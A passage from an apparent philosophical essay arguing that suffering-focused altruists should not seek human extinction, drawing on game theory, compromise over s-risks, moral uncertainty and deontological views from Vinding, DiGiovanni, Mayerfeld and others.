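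He also draws on game theory. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran simulations of repeated games in which players could cooperate or cheat. In simple games, the winning strategy was to begin by cooperating, continue as long as the other player did, and retaliate against cheating. When players sometimes made mistakes, a more generous version that left about one offence in ten unpunished did better. He applies this to suffering-focused altruists, who will need other people's help many times and are unlikely to get it if they are trying to bring about what those people most fear.

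In an online exchange about s-risks, a participant who did not give suffering unusual weight proposed a compromise of this kind. Everybody would spend some time thinking about s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them. In return, suffering-focused altruists would do fewer things that tended to lead to the destruction of the world. A suffering-focused participant accepted.

The participant who made the offer was not especially worried about s-risks. He guessed that they were about 100 times less likely than the risks he usually worked on, and that the available measures against them were perhaps 10 times less effective. But he thought research into s-risks was worth some resources, partly because he preferred that people not try to convert others to suffering-focused ethics. Anyone who wants more of this research has an incentive to do so if only suffering-focused people work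 on it, and less of an incentive if people with ordinary values do some of the work. He also suggested that his own side try to resist extortion, since threats to cause suffering are one way an s-risk could arise.

The figures from the previous section show how both sides could benefit by cooperating. The future was worth 28 to a person who weighted suffering and happiness equally, and −44 to one who gave suffering ten times the weight. Suppose the first person funds a project that raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, and the second lobbies successfully to lower it by five. Their efforts cancel out. If they had instead pooled their money to cut the chance of an s-risk outcome from 10 to 9 per cent, the future would have been worth 29.2 to the first and −35.6 to the second.

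However, the first person gains 1.2 from the compromise but would have gained 1.75 from the survival project if nobody had opposed it, so she has a selfish reason to compromise only if she expects effective opposition. Very few people work on s-risks, so they may have little to bargain with. The terms would also be objectionable if one side were asking for a reward for not killing people. The compromise is more defensible if suffering-focused altruists offer to give up things they are entitled to do, such as lobbying against space settlement, and don't count refraining from violence as a concession, since they have no right to use it.

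Vinding also cautions that people tend to trust consequentialists less than others, and that observers of any bargain may conclude that someone who trades one moral aim for another would abandon any principle. This does not rule out a compromise, but it makes reliability more important for people already seen as calculating.

### Moral uncertainty

DiGiovanni also appeals to moral uncertainty. Somebody who thinks an empty world would be better could be mistaken, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. He also says that deliberately raising the risk of extinction would strongly conflict with most duty-based views.

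They are much less critical of a person who merely works on something else. DiGiovanni compares her to someone who doesn't give as much as she can to the most effective charity. Ord has argued that we have a stronger duty to prevent extinction because past generations handed down a legacy that we should not let end with us. DiGiovanni replies that an inherited obligation can be too burdensome, and that we may owe more to the victims of our ancestors' atrocities than to those ancestors' hopes. Ord and DiGiovanni disagree about whether we must prevent extinction, but neither thinks we may cause it.

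How much protection moral uncertainty provides depends on how one handles it. A common method is to weight what is at stake under each moral theory by one's confidence in that theory. Total utilitarianism then tends to dominate decisions about the long-term future, because the value it assigns to happy lives keeps growing with their number. DiGiovanni points out that the stakes grow in the same way under theories that add up suffering. If someone expects a sufficiently large and miserable population, this method could lead her to favour extinction even though most of the theories she takes seriously forbid causing it. To avoid this, she would need a method that limits the influence of any single theory, or a rule that she keeps to however large the numbers get.

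### What if success were certain?

Many of these reasons are about consequences, so a critic can object that they would no longer apply if the consequences changed. Vinding largely agrees. He says that on the two moral views he defends, it would in some hypothetical scenario be right to press a button that ended sentient life, if the alternative were for life to continue with the extreme suffering it contains.

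He denies that this is obviously absurd, and asks whether we would still call it absurd if we had to watch the being now suffering most on Earth. Like Ajantaival, he also asks whether we would create a world containing such suffering, though he does not claim that declining to create a world is morally equivalent to ending one. Neither question does much to justify killing people who are not in agony and want to live.

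Suppose, then, that an act was certain to end all sentient life painlessly. The table shows what would happen to each reason against it.

| Reason | If success were certain |
|---|---|
| Worse successors might replace us | Lapses only if the act also prevents sentient life elsewhere and in the future |
| A failed attempt would leave a more dangerous world | Lapses |
| The attempt would damage the cause of reducing suffering | Lapses, because no suffering would remain to reduce |
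| Cooperation brings future benefits | Lapses |
| One has promised not to do it | Survives if promises bind us apart from their results |
| One's moral views may be wrong | Survives, but may not be decisive |
| A rule against violence has the best results | Lapses in this case |
| Killing people who want to live is wrong in itself | Survives, unless large enough stakes can override it |

Axelrod's results illustrate why the usual case for cooperation would no longer apply just before extinction. Players in repeated games benefit from cooperating because they will meet again. When both know which round is the last, neither has a selfish reason to cooperate in it, and extinction would be the last round for everyone. People who foresee this will be wary of working with anyone who would betray them at the end, so suffering-focused altruists have a good reason to become people who would never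 do so. But by the final round, they would already have received any benefits of being trustworthy.

Vinding thinks that even someone who only wants to minimise suffering should probably adopt an exceptionless rule of this kind, much as Ajantaival recommends practically absolute nonviolence, because people can feel certain and be wrong. If people who felt sure of success were right one time in a hundred, their chances would be no better than those of the campaign with a 1 per cent chance, and even slight damage to cooperation would make their attempts harmful. So in practice, someone who makes an exception whenever she feels certain will probably do worse by her own standards than someone who never makes one. But this argument doesn't support the rule in cases where success really is certain, and the same is true of Ajantaival's.

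Other defenders of suffering-focused ethics do not rely on such arguments. Vinding quotes Jamie Mayerfeld, who thinks that no amount of bliss can justify allowing one being to endure lifelong torture, but is "sure that it is wrong to seek the destruction of sentient life", even by painless means. Mayerfeld thinks there may be a crucial difference between believing it would have been better if the world had never existed and taking it upon ourselves to destroy the life in it. Clark Wolf holds that a duty not to kill can override the duty to relieve suffering, and that policymakers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living.

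Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, argues that a Buddhist who wants to end suffering would not achieve her aim by destroying the world, just as an oncologist who wants to rid her patients of cancer does not succeed when a patient dies, although the cancer is gone. Someone who only wants there to be less suffering can reject the comparison, because she would count an empty world as a success. But the comparison applies to anyone whose aim is to help the beings who suffer, and the certainty that an act would kill everyone gives such a person no reason to do it.
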